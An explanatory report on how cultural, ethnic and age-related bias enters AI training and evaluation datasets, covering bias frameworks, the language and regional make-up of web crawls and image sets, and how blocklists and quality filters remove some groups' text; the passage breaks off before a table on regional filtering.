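# Sources of cultural, ethnic and age-related bias in datasets used to develop, train and evaluate AI systems

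## What dataset bias means and where it can enter

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between what a group of people is like and how a dataset records them, or between how it records one group and another. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as web pages, photographs, voice recordings or hospital records, that developers use to build or test an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Collecting more data in the same way tends to even out noise, meaning random errors that affect everyone alike, but it does not remove bias, which skews a group's records in a consistent direction.

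Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, distinguish three harms that such bias can lead to. In a quality-of-service harm, a system works less well for some users than for others. In a representational harm, a group is portrayed in a stereotyped or demeaning way, or not portrayed at all. In an allocational harm, jobs, credit, medical care or other resources are distributed unequally. A biased dataset can contribute to any of these harms, but so can a model's design and the way an organisation uses it.

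### What a dataset does

In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing out the rules a program should follow, and an algorithm adjusts the program (the model) until its outputs fit the examples. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with a loan approval system. Each example is a past applicant. The features are facts such as income, occupation and debts, and the label is the answer the model should learn to give, here whether the person paid the loan back. Out of 1,000 applicants, the team might use 600 as training data, 100 as validation data for choosing between versions of the model, and 300 as test data, which it leaves untouched until the end. It may also run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that many teams use to score and compare their models.

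Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in several stages that use different data. The model first learns language and facts from the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. Instruction-tuning data pair requests with good responses. Preference data record which of several model answers people preferred, and developers use them to make the model more helpful and less harmful. A group can be well covered in the corpus but absent from the preference data, or the reverse.

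### Where people decide what goes in

Bano and Zowghi (2026) stress that people choose what data to collect and how to label and categorise them, so the data an AI system receives are not a neutral record of reality. People make these choices at six points.

1. Source. Somebody picks the place the examples come from, such as a web crawl, one hospital's archive or the users of an app, and with it the population the dataset can describe.
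2. Collection. Even a good source yields only some of its people. A hospital may hold test results only for patients whom doctors thought ill enough to screen.
3. Filtering. Developers discard duplicates, errors and unwanted material, often with a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which items stay. Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez (2025), in *Demographic Benchmarking*, use the name transformation bias for cleaning steps that put a subgroup at a disadvantage. A rule that drops extreme values of age, for instance, drops the oldest people first.
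4. Recording of attributes. A form may ask for age or ethnicity or leave them out, and it offers some categories and not others.
5. Labelling. Annotators, the people who attach labels, ratings or preferences to data, supply judgments that the model then treats as correct.
6. Testing. Somebody decides which items go into the test set or benchmark, and which score to publish.

### Under-representation, misrepresentation and label bias

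A group is under-represented in a dataset when its share of the dataset is smaller than its share of the reference population, the population the dataset is compared with. Whether a group counts as under-represented can therefore depend on which population is chosen. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the example of a dataset gathered through smartphone apps, which can miss older people because they are less likely to own a smartphone.

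Misrepresentation means that a dataset includes a group but shows it in a distorted or stereotyped way. For example, a photo library could include the right share of people over 70 but show nearly all of them in hospital beds or care homes. Counting the people in each age group would not reveal this bias.

Label bias means that the recorded answer is wrong more often, or wrong in a different direction, for one group than for another. Suppose a manager scores job applicants for suitability and gives a 60-year-old a lower score than a 30-year-old with the same skills and record. The data includes both applicants and describes their careers correctly, but the score that the model learns to predict is wrong.

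These faults can occur together, but they need different repairs. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a medical researcher finds that a model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women. She retrains it with additional records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves. In the second, her co-worker has a model that predicts which job applicants are suitable, trained on people's ratings of résumés, and it underrates women. Adding many more women's résumés doesn't change this, because the same kind of people rated the new résumés.

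### Suresh and Guttag's sources of harm

Much of the current vocabulary for dataset bias comes from a paper by Harini Suresh and John Guttag, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They objected to the general complaint that "data is biased" because it ignores the process that produced the data. The 2019 version of their paper listed six sources of harm, and the 2021 version added a seventh, learning bias.

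| Source of harm | How it arises | Does it concern data? |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world as it is or was leads to harmful outputs, even with perfect sampling and measurement | Yes |
| Representation bias | The sample contains too little of some part of the population, and the model works poorly for that part | Yes |
| Measurement bias | A recorded feature or label stands in for something else, and does so less faithfully for some groups | Yes |
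| Aggregation bias | A single model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | Mainly the model |
| Learning bias | Choices made in training widen the gaps between groups | No, the training method |
| Evaluation bias | The benchmark does not resemble the people who will use the system, or the chosen score conceals a gap | Yes, the test data, and also the choice of score |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than the problem it was built to solve | No, the use |

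Some notation helps explain why the résumé model did not improve. *X* and *Y* are the things developers want to know about people, such as an applicant's skills (*X*) and true suitability (*Y*). A sampling step *s* selects some people from the whole population. Two recording steps, *r* and *t*, turn *X* and *Y* into the stand-ins that the dataset holds, *X′* (the résumé) and *Y′* (the rating). Training finds a function from *X′* to *Y′*, but developers want one from *X* to *Y*. Representation bias lies in *s* or in the choice of population, so collecting data on more people can fix it. Measurement bias lies in *r* and *t*, so it also affects new examples, which pass through the same two steps. Historical bias lies in *X* and *Y* themselves, so more of the same data will not remove it, although Suresh and Guttag note that deliberately over- or under-sampling some groups may counteract it.

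Historical bias is the hardest kind to fit within the definition of dataset bias. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A set of photographs of those chief executives in which 5% were women would have matched the group exactly. Whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same share is a question of values, which measurement can't settle. With text, a corpus can accurately record what people wrote about an ethnic group or about older people and still misrepresent those groups, because the writing itself may be inaccurate. Much of what Suresh and Guttag class as historical bias in text is therefore also misrepresentation.

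Their definition of representation bias also goes beyond under-representation to include groups that appear in the right proportion but have too few examples for a model to learn from well. They give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even if the sample matches that share exactly, the model has few examples of pregnancy and will probably be less reliable for pregnant people.

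Aggregation bias arises in the model, but the data can make it hard to detect. Suresh and Guttag cite a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, for which researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts. Phrases that would seem aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. A dataset that labels these posts only as "English, United States" does not show developers that the same phrase can mean different things in different communities.

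The framework is still used, with changes. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) credit their list to Suresh and Guttag, but they separate labelling from measurement, add feedback (a model's outputs becoming its next training data) and do not list evaluation separately. They also add two sources for newer systems. Retrieval bias arises because many systems now look up documents before they answer, and the search tends to favour well-documented subjects and widely written languages. Someone who asks about a benefit scheme in Santali, an Indian language with almost no digital text, may get an answer drawn from an English circular, or no answer. Memory bias occurs when an AI agent stores a mistaken guess about a person ("likely low income") and carries it into every later exchange. Both sources extend the term "dataset" to collections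 that a system consults after training.

### How an average can hide a group

Evaluation bias needs a worked example, because the arithmetic is easy to underestimate. Take a test set of 2,000 items, of which 1,900 (95%) come from a majority group and 100 (5%) from a minority. The model gets 95 of the majority's items wrong, an error rate of 5%, and 30 of the minority's, an error rate of 30%. That makes 125 errors in 2,000 items:

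0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.75% + 1.5% = 6.25%

The model fails the minority six times as often as the majority, but anyone who sees only the 6.25% overall error rate will assume that it works about equally well for everybody. The average can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. A rival with 4% error for the majority and 40% for the minority looks better because its overall error rate is 5.8%. With these group shares, an improvement of one percentage point for the majority outweighs, in the average, any loss of less than 19 points for the minority.

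Suresh and Guttag report that dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two common benchmarks for face analysis. In the 2018 study Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face classifiers group by group. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, according to a summary by Darapaneni and colleagues. If darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of a benchmark, a 34.7% error rate for them would add only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. Publishing the separate rates had an effect. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, the companies named in the original study had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while a company it had not named had not.

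Scoring each group separately is the obvious remedy, but it has limits. With only 100 minority items, the 30% error rate in the example has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A group's score can also hide differences within the group. If 20 of those 100 items came from people over 75 and the model got 14 of them wrong, their error rate would be 70%, against 20% for the rest of the minority. An intersectional group is one defined by two or more attributes, such as women over 75 of one ethnicity. Bano and Zowghi warn that a system that looks fair on each attribute separately can still disadvantage people with a particular combination of attributes.

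### Why age, ethnicity and culture behave differently

Before a score can be split by group, someone has to decide who belongs to which group. Technical papers on fairness often treat this as a detail and write "the protected attribute (e.g. race or gender)", as if attributes were interchangeable. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) argues that anyone who applies a method designed for one attribute to another should have to justify doing so. Wang grants that many measures, such as wage comparisons, do work across attributes, but problems arise when the attributes differ in kind.

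A record that gives a person's age instead of their birth date is out of date within a year. The more common problem is that developers divide ages into groups. For German Credit, a much-used dataset of 1,000 bank customers, *FairContrast* (2025) follows earlier work in separating "younger" from "older" customers at the age of 25, because that split had shown the greatest potential for discrimination, and treats the older group as privileged. Ageism, meaning stereotyping, prejudice or discrimination on the ground of age, can affect young people, but a test built on this split puts customers aged 26 and 80 in the same group, so it cannot detect any disadvantage that begins at 70. The same paper divides age into nine values for a dataset of patients. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) argues that machine-learning researchers often choose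 categories for the convenience of their algorithms, and develops methods that keep attributes such as age as numbers.

Ethnicity means membership of a group that shares ancestry, history or customs. It has no natural scale, and the list of groups depends on the country. The American federal standards used in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) have six categories of race and ethnicity: White, Black, Hispanic, Indigenous peoples of the United States, Asians and Pacific Islanders together, and people who belong to several groups. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) reports that many academic datasets use at least Latino, Asian, White, Black and Other, a scheme that dates from the 2000 US Census. These labels would miss most of what matters in India, where Darapaneni and colleagues name caste, language and region among the main bases of disadvantage. They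 add that surnames and postal codes can reveal caste to a model even when caste is not an input.

Even institutions in the same country classify race and ethnicity differently. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) describes an attempt to combine records from 56 American health care institutions, which used ten different schemes. Other studies it cites found that some patients' recorded category changed over time. Their ancestry had not changed, so the change came from the form, the clerk or the patient's own answer.

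Culture, the shared knowledge, values, norms and ways of speaking of a community, has no agreed list of categories. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) defines a culture as any group that combines attributes such as region, ethnicity, religion and age with the areas of life in which language varies. Under this definition, Indonesian men and dog lovers in Albuquerque are both cultures. No dataset could sample evenly from every culture the definition allows, so researchers use a stand-in. Among 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) examined, 36% used nationality. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers and found that the makers of cultural datasets rely more on coarse stand-ins, such as languages or countries, than on established theories from social science.

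Each proxy for culture leaves something out. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticises test sets that equate a country with a culture, because they ignore ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within it. It also cites a test set that treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture" and so overlooks Arabic speakers who live elsewhere. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) defends such proxies as useful evidence of how communities communicate, as long as nobody treats that evidence as complete. A somewhat finer unit is the locale, which pairs a language with a region, such as Arabic in Egypt. It separates Arabic speakers in Egypt from those in Morocco, but still groups together Egyptians of different religions and ages.

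## Which regions and cultures supply web text and images

Most of the text and images in AI training data come from the web, so a dataset's make-up depends heavily on who publishes there. The largest free supplier of web text is Common Crawl, an American non-profit that copies more than two billion pages in a typical month. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation found that at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. More than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl.

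### How a web-scale dataset is gathered

A web crawler downloads the pages on a seed list of known addresses, then follows their links to find more. It can't visit every page it finds, so it has to prioritize. Common Crawl ranks sites using PageRank and harmonic centrality, which measures how closely the rest of the web links to a site. For a site *x*, harmonic centrality is the sum of 1/*d*(*y*, *x*) over every other site *y*, where *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links leading from *y* to *x*. A site that links directly to *x* adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to *x* adds nothing. A local newspaper in Malawi that few other sites link to will therefore rank far below a well-known British one, and the crawler may fetch few of its pages.

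A language detector then labels each page. Common Crawl's detector can recognise 160 languages, and a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none. It names up to three languages per page, but the published language shares count only the main one. Teams that build training data sort the pages by language, discard those they consider low-quality (a step with biases of its own) and deduplicate the rest, deleting repeated copies such as an agency story that fifty newspapers ran word for word. FineWeb, a widely used English collection, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages, both came from Common Crawl in this way.

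None of these steps compares the result with the world's population. A community's share of the data depends on how many websites its members run, which language they write in and how many other sites link to those websites.

### The languages of Common Crawl

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, lists each language's share of pages in an early 2026 Common Crawl release. The table compares some of these shares with the percentage of the world's population that speaks each language, calculated from the paper's speaker counts and a world population of 8.2 billion. The counts include second-language speakers, so many people are counted under more than one language.

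| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of people who speak it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 18% | 2.2 |
| German | 5.98% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.72% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99% | 13% | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 6.8% | 0.7 |
| Czech | 1.15% | 0.12% | 9.4 |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 2.4% | 0.5 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 4.5% | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 0.049% | 1.0% | 0.05 |
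| Tagalog | 0.010% | 1.0% | 0.01 |

English has by far the most web pages, but German, Japanese and Czech have more pages per speaker. Arabic has about a seventh of the pages expected from its number of speakers, and Tagalog about a hundredth. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, yet *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset for Indian languages, reports that Hindi makes up 0.2% of Common Crawl and all Indian languages together around 1%.

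Some of this gap is measurement error. Burkert and colleagues warn that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. But Maltese and Kinyarwanda both use the Latin alphabet, and each has 0.003% of the pages, although Maltese has about 520,000 speakers and Kinyarwanda 13 million. The European Union publishes its laws in Maltese, which is one of its official languages. Tagalog, which also uses the Latin alphabet, has roughly 80 million speakers, many of them online, but the Philippine web is mostly in English.

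The crawl may also contain more English than the web does. Estimates of the web's share of English vary widely. In W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, English accounts for 49.5% of websites in August 2026. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI) counts pages instead, and its *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) puts English at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI argues that earlier methods favoured English because they neglected multilingual sites. According to its *WWW State of Multilingualism*, 33.7% of those million sites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each, or about three language versions per site across all the sites (0.663 × 1 + 0.337 × 7). If a bank's site has an English version and six others, a method that records one language per site may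 count the whole site as English.

If OBDILCI's estimate is right, English's share of Common Crawl is nearly twice its share of the popular web. Part of the imbalance would then come from how Common Crawl selects pages, which is easier to change than who publishes online. But the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of pages.

English's share grows further when people turn web pages into datasets. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, examined datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. By volume, 57% of the data with language labels was in English, and multilingual datasets that include English made up another 30%. Of the languages labelled, 96% appeared only in multilingual datasets, usually in just a few. English-only datasets accounted for 79% of all downloads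 to date but 68% of those in November 2025, so demand for other languages may be growing.

### Wikipedia and other heavily used sources

Developers often add Wikipedia to their training data because volunteers edit it carefully and anyone may reuse it, but its coverage is geographically uneven. In 2014, Mark Graham and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute mapped more than three million articles about places and events in 44 language editions. Over half were about places or events within a circle around western and central Europe that covers about 2.5% of the world's land. The group later found that more edits came from the Netherlands than from all of Africa, which suggests that outsiders wrote much of the material on African places.

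Those maps are more than a decade old, but a related imbalance remains in Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) examined its entries on people. All of them had a name in English, 68.2% had one in German, 18.2% in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili. Short descriptions of the person were rarer, with 88.1% of entries having one in English and only 1.8% in Swahili. Women made up 18.1% of the people listed as speaking or writing German, but only 12.6% of those listed for Bengali.

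In a language with few web pages, a small number of institutions can supply a larger share of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media, including both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters, supplied 6.5% of the Amharic pages in FineWeb-2, compared with 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. Russian and Chinese state media publish a great deal, but their shares are small because those languages have so many other pages. Government-controlled outlets supplied 43.7% of the Amharic state-media pages.

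### Why language is a poor stand-in for culture

The share of each language in a corpus does not show which regions its English or Arabic comes from. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to label the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 by region, using only their web addresses. An address may end in a country code, such as .eg for Egypt, or contain a marker such as "en-GB". This method gave a region for 25.6% of the documents. Most of the rest had addresses with no sign of a region, so an Indian writer's blog on a .com site may well have no label.

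The researchers then compared what people write about in different locales. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each locale, grouped them into topics and assigned each topic to one of 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, values or artefacts. They compared the resulting profiles using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two profiles are identical. They also split single locales into random halves to see how much distance arises by chance, and found 0.0019 or less in 95% of the splits. The distance was 0.071 between English in India and English in the United States, and 0.079 between Arabic in Egypt and Arabic in Morocco, both around forty times the 0.0019 figure. Chinese in mainland China and Chinese in Taiwan were closer, at 0.047.

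The topics do differ, but the study doesn't reliably show how. Two people who assigned topics to the categories by hand often disagreed, and the final automatic labels matched their agreed choice only 22.4% of the time. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis 1,000 times with labels scrambled at that error rate. The same-language differences remained larger than expected by chance in every run, although their exact ranking changed.

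Part of the difference comes from who writes in each language. In India's 2011 census, only about one person in ten reported speaking English, and English speakers are on average better educated and more urban than other Indians, so English pages from India are a poor sample of the country. Moroccans write in French as well as Arabic, and many speak an Amazigh language at home, so a collection of Arabic pages from Morocco misses much of Moroccan life. When developers pool all English or all Arabic pages, the regions with the most text dominate, and the amount of text per region varies by more than a factor of 100.

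The same problem appears in chatbots' answers. Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked two older ones, GPT-4 and the French model Mixtral, to list the top 100 singers, bands and composers, and recorded the artists' countries. Most came from Western countries, above all the United States, and very few from Asia or Africa. GPT-4 did not list significantly more artists from China when asked in Chinese. This is weak evidence, because Kruspe ran each question only three times, but it suggests that a model can handle a language well even if its answers reflect little of the speakers' culture.

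### The geography of image datasets

Images carry cultural information that captions leave out, such as what a kitchen or a wedding looks like. In 2017, Shreya Shankar and colleagues at Google estimated where the photographs came from in two leading datasets: ImageNet, which was behind much of the progress in image recognition, and Open Images, which Google drew from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Of the ImageNet photographs whose country they could identify, about 45% came from the United States, 2% from India and 1% from China. In Open Images, about 32% came from the United States. The team also found that a classifier trained on ImageNet was less likely to recognise a bridegroom in photographs from Ethiopia and Pakistan than in those from the United States and Australia.

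In 2019, Terrance DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes with very different incomes. The systems made about 10% more errors on items from homes with less than $50 a month than on those from homes with more than $3,500. Accuracy was also 15 to 20 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. Some systems labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food, apparently because they had learned to associate soap with a bottle beside a sink. The researchers attributed the errors both to where the training photographs came from and to the use of English words to search for them. Dollar Street has since become a standard test of whether image systems work in poorer homes.

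Datasets from 2026 are much larger, but many still draw on the same kinds of source. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 103.8 million captioned images for training image generators. About 65 million came from two earlier datasets built from Common Crawl, 19 million from Flickr, and 13.8 million from image generators. An AI model labelled a random sample of about five million images, and European and North American settings dominated. Children, teenagers and elderly people appeared less often than other adults. Nobody checked these labels by hand at scale, and a model trained on mostly Western photographs may misread other settings, so the audit is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size.

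MONET also excluded the non-English part of LAION-5B, one of its sources, on the grounds that translating captions would give more reliable multilingual coverage than the short, noisy descriptions on web pages. But translating captions into Tamil doesn't add the photographs that Tamil speakers published with Tamil text. *Chitrakshara* instead took images from web pages in Indian languages. It combined 95 crawls from 2013 to 2023 to obtain more than 230 million web addresses, because each crawl held so few such pages.

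### People who write little online

People without internet access publish almost nothing on the web themselves. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. In high-income countries, 94% of people used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Even people with access may use a phone every day for calls, videos and private messages without ever writing on a page that a crawler can reach.

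Older authors are harder to count than speakers of a particular language, because a web page rarely gives its author's age. Common Crawl publishes statistics on languages and web domains but none on age. Data on who uses individual sites offers some evidence. For its 2019 model GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and others had voted up. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 44% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they used Reddit, compared with 3% of those aged 65 and over. Choosing pages through Reddit therefore gives older people very little say, even in a country where most of them are online. The web has plenty of text about old age, but its writers may also be younger relatives, journalists and companies.

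Speakers of mainly oral languages may have internet access and still add little text in those languages to the web. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists about 7,000 living languages and records a writing system for only about 4,000 of them. Many people also speak one language and write another. An Egyptian may tell a story in Egyptian Arabic but write it in Modern Standard Arabic, so a text corpus that includes the written story doesn't capture how they normally talk.

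### Whether larger crawls close the gap

These gaps may shrink as crawls grow, because even a tiny share of a huge collection can be a lot of text. English made up about 46% of Common Crawl in the statistics Kruspe cited, and about 41% in early 2026. Al Ghussin and colleagues found at least 50 documents for every combination of world region and cultural category in their full collection. An earlier version, which included only about a fiftieth of the English text, had shown no adequate coverage of the Caribbean in any category.

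But English pages filled that gap. In the affected regions, English text increased 46- to 56-fold, while text in the main local languages stayed the same. This was almost inevitable because the earlier version had cut only English, and it doesn't predict what a larger crawl would find in other languages. It does show that a region can look well covered while text in its own languages remains scarce. For Chichewa in Malawi, the full collection held 546 documents.

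According to Common Crawl's figures on web domains, African country domains accounted for 0.30% of pages in 2017 and 0.61% in 2026, while European ones rose from 21.5% to 29.7%. Much of the crawl in both years came from addresses such as .com, which aren't tied to a continent. Among pages whose domains are tied to one, Africa's share grew from about 1.0% to 1.3%, although the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

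Crawling more pages does not always add more local writers. In 34% of the locales that Al Ghussin and colleagues analysed, over half the documents came from a single web domain, and in 83 locales all of them did. The dominant domain was typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated text.

Changing where the crawler starts may help more than letting it run longer. In 2024 Common Crawl began asking speakers of other languages to suggest websites, which it adds to its seed list. According to Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, 67 people had helped to add more than 4,700 addresses at the time of writing. That is few compared with the 2.2 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 release, but each address can lead to many pages, including ones that few other sites link to. To represent people who do not publish in writing, developers would have to collect other data, such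 as recorded speech.

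## How filtering removes some groups' text and images

Developers often discard most of what a crawler collects. Much of it is spam, error messages or pornography, which is of little use for training a model. But filters rely on rough signs of bad text, such as a particular word or little resemblance to Wikipedia, and ordinary writing by or about some groups is more likely to contain these signs.

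### Language identification

An early filter estimates the probability that a page is in the wanted language and drops pages below a cutoff. For English, Meta used a cutoff of 0.5 for its first LLaMA model, while Google used 0.99 for C4, a large collection it built from Common Crawl in 2019. If a caterer in Lahore has a page written in English but lists the dishes in Urdu, the page might meet Meta's cutoff but not Google's.

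*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied ten language and quality filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had written a page about themselves. The study inferred each site's country from the places it mentioned. Some English pages from countries where English is not the main language failed the language filters, because language detectors assume that a page has only one language. The study probably understates this loss, since it included only pages that one detector had scored above 0.5. For other languages, Ziems and colleagues warn that unreliable detection removes minority dialects and languages with little text online.

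### Word blocklists

Google dropped every page from C4 that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list originally kept offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. It includes "sex", so the filter can remove a page about menopause or a census table headed "age and sex" as well as pornography. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents by topic and found that only 31% fell under largely sexual topics. Other topics included medicine, science, law and politics.

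The same researchers estimated the dialect of each document with a classifier trained on 60 million tweets. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned. The list includes a slur that some Black speakers use among themselves without offence. The percentages may be inaccurate because the dialect classifier later proved unreliable on web pages.

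### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely a sentence is to be offensive, rather than checking it for fixed words. It learns to do this from examples that people have labelled, so it also learns any bias in their labels.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compares seven filters on English text from Common Crawl that mentions people listed in Wikidata. It groups these people by gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed.

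| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs (Hatebase) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

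C4's blocklist and the toxicity classifier removed more mentions of women than of men. Pornography partly explains this, since "pornographic actor" was the most commonly removed occupation among Western women. Differences by origin were inconsistent. The blocklist removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people, while the list of slurs removed more. The most common matches on the list of slurs included "married to", as well as "slave" and "blacks", which also occur in ordinary history writing.

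This is some evidence that filters don't all disadvantage the same groups. But it covers only people notable enough to be in Wikidata, and a filter may treat writing about a Nigerian politician differently from writing by an ordinary Nigerian.

### Quality classifiers

Quality classifiers removed far more than the other filters. To build one, developers collect examples of writing they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, books or pages that Reddit users recommended. They train the classifier to tell these from random web pages, then use it to score the rest of the crawl. A grandmother's blog about her church choir may get a low score only because it shares little vocabulary with an encyclopedia. Older people again have little influence over examples chosen through Reddit.

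In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favoured papers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

Lucy and colleagues found that some quality classifiers act largely as topic filters. They also tested a set of simple rules on length, repetition and symbols that DeepMind devised for its Gopher model. The rules removed somewhat more pages from eastern Asia (31%) than from northern Europe (26%). Removal rates differed much more by topic, with the rules removing 47% of a group of pages about fashion and women but 19% of a group about law. Groups that write more about the topics these filters remove most often will lose more text, whatever their dialect. None of these text studies reports results by the writer's age, so it is unknown how much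 text older or younger writers lose.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

African American Language (AAL), also called African American English, is a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. One of its rules is the habitual "be", as in "he be driving", which means that he drives regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for AAL in 12 open pretraining corpora, using the same dialect classifier as Dodge and colleagues.

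African American Language accounted for 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, 0.007% in RedPajama, between 0.01% and 0.03% in five other corpora, and between 0.07% and 0.12% in another four, including C4. The highest share was 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, whose makers filter relatively little. That figure comes from a sample and has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points.

Two comparisons suggest how much filtering reduces the share of African American Language (AAL) in a dataset. The version of C4 without the blocklist has 447,032 documents that count as AAL, and the standard version has 280,604. That is a loss of 37%, while the corpus as a whole shrank by about 8%. In FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, the share of AAL is roughly a thirtieth of FineWeb's.

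Even without the blocklist, AAL made up only 0.11% of C4. Black Americans are about one in seven US residents, but many don't speak AAL, and those who do often write in standard English on public websites. Filtering reduces AAL's share further, but most of the gap was probably there already.

The researchers also asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 of the C4 texts. The annotators found features of AAL in 44.7% of the documents that the classifier gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23.0% of those it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the wrongly classified pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Weighting the results by the number of documents at each probability level gives a rate of about 42% for all documents scoring at least 50%. If that rate held for every C4 document counted as AAL, the true share would be about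 0.03% instead of 0.07%, plus any AAL that the classifier missed, which the study did not measure.

C4 under-represents AAL, and the text it does contain with features of AAL is often a poor record of how speakers write. The annotators thought 51% of these texts were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those appeared to be machine-written, and others came from companies imitating AAL in advertisements. About 12% of the documents classed as AAL shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but don't show how people usually talk.

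The annotators also judged 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 to reinforce stereotypes and 28.9% to be inappropriate for a model to produce. These two figures are weak because the annotators agreed poorly on both judgments. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was −0.02 for stereotypes and 0.19 for appropriateness, compared with 0.75 for whether a text had features of AAL.

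Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower scores to documents classed as African American Language (AAL) than to those classed as White Mainstream English, so they would discard more of the AAL. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, which is surprising given the earlier studies.

The 13-to-3 result is less reliable than it appears because the test used documents that the dialect classifier had scored at 80% or more, and annotators had confirmed at most 31% of such documents in C4. The filters may have been giving low scores to lists of rappers' names, which a developer would rightly discard. A second test avoided this problem by using transcripts of recorded conversations between AAL speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored these transcripts above hip hop lyrics and tweets in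 AAL, but the test had no matching conversations in standard English, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally.

### Sentences about different regions

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on Common Crawl sentences: C4's blocklist, the Hatebase list of slurs and two toxicity classifiers. They also ran three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. The table shows how often four of these seven systems flagged sentences mentioning people or nationalities from some regions.

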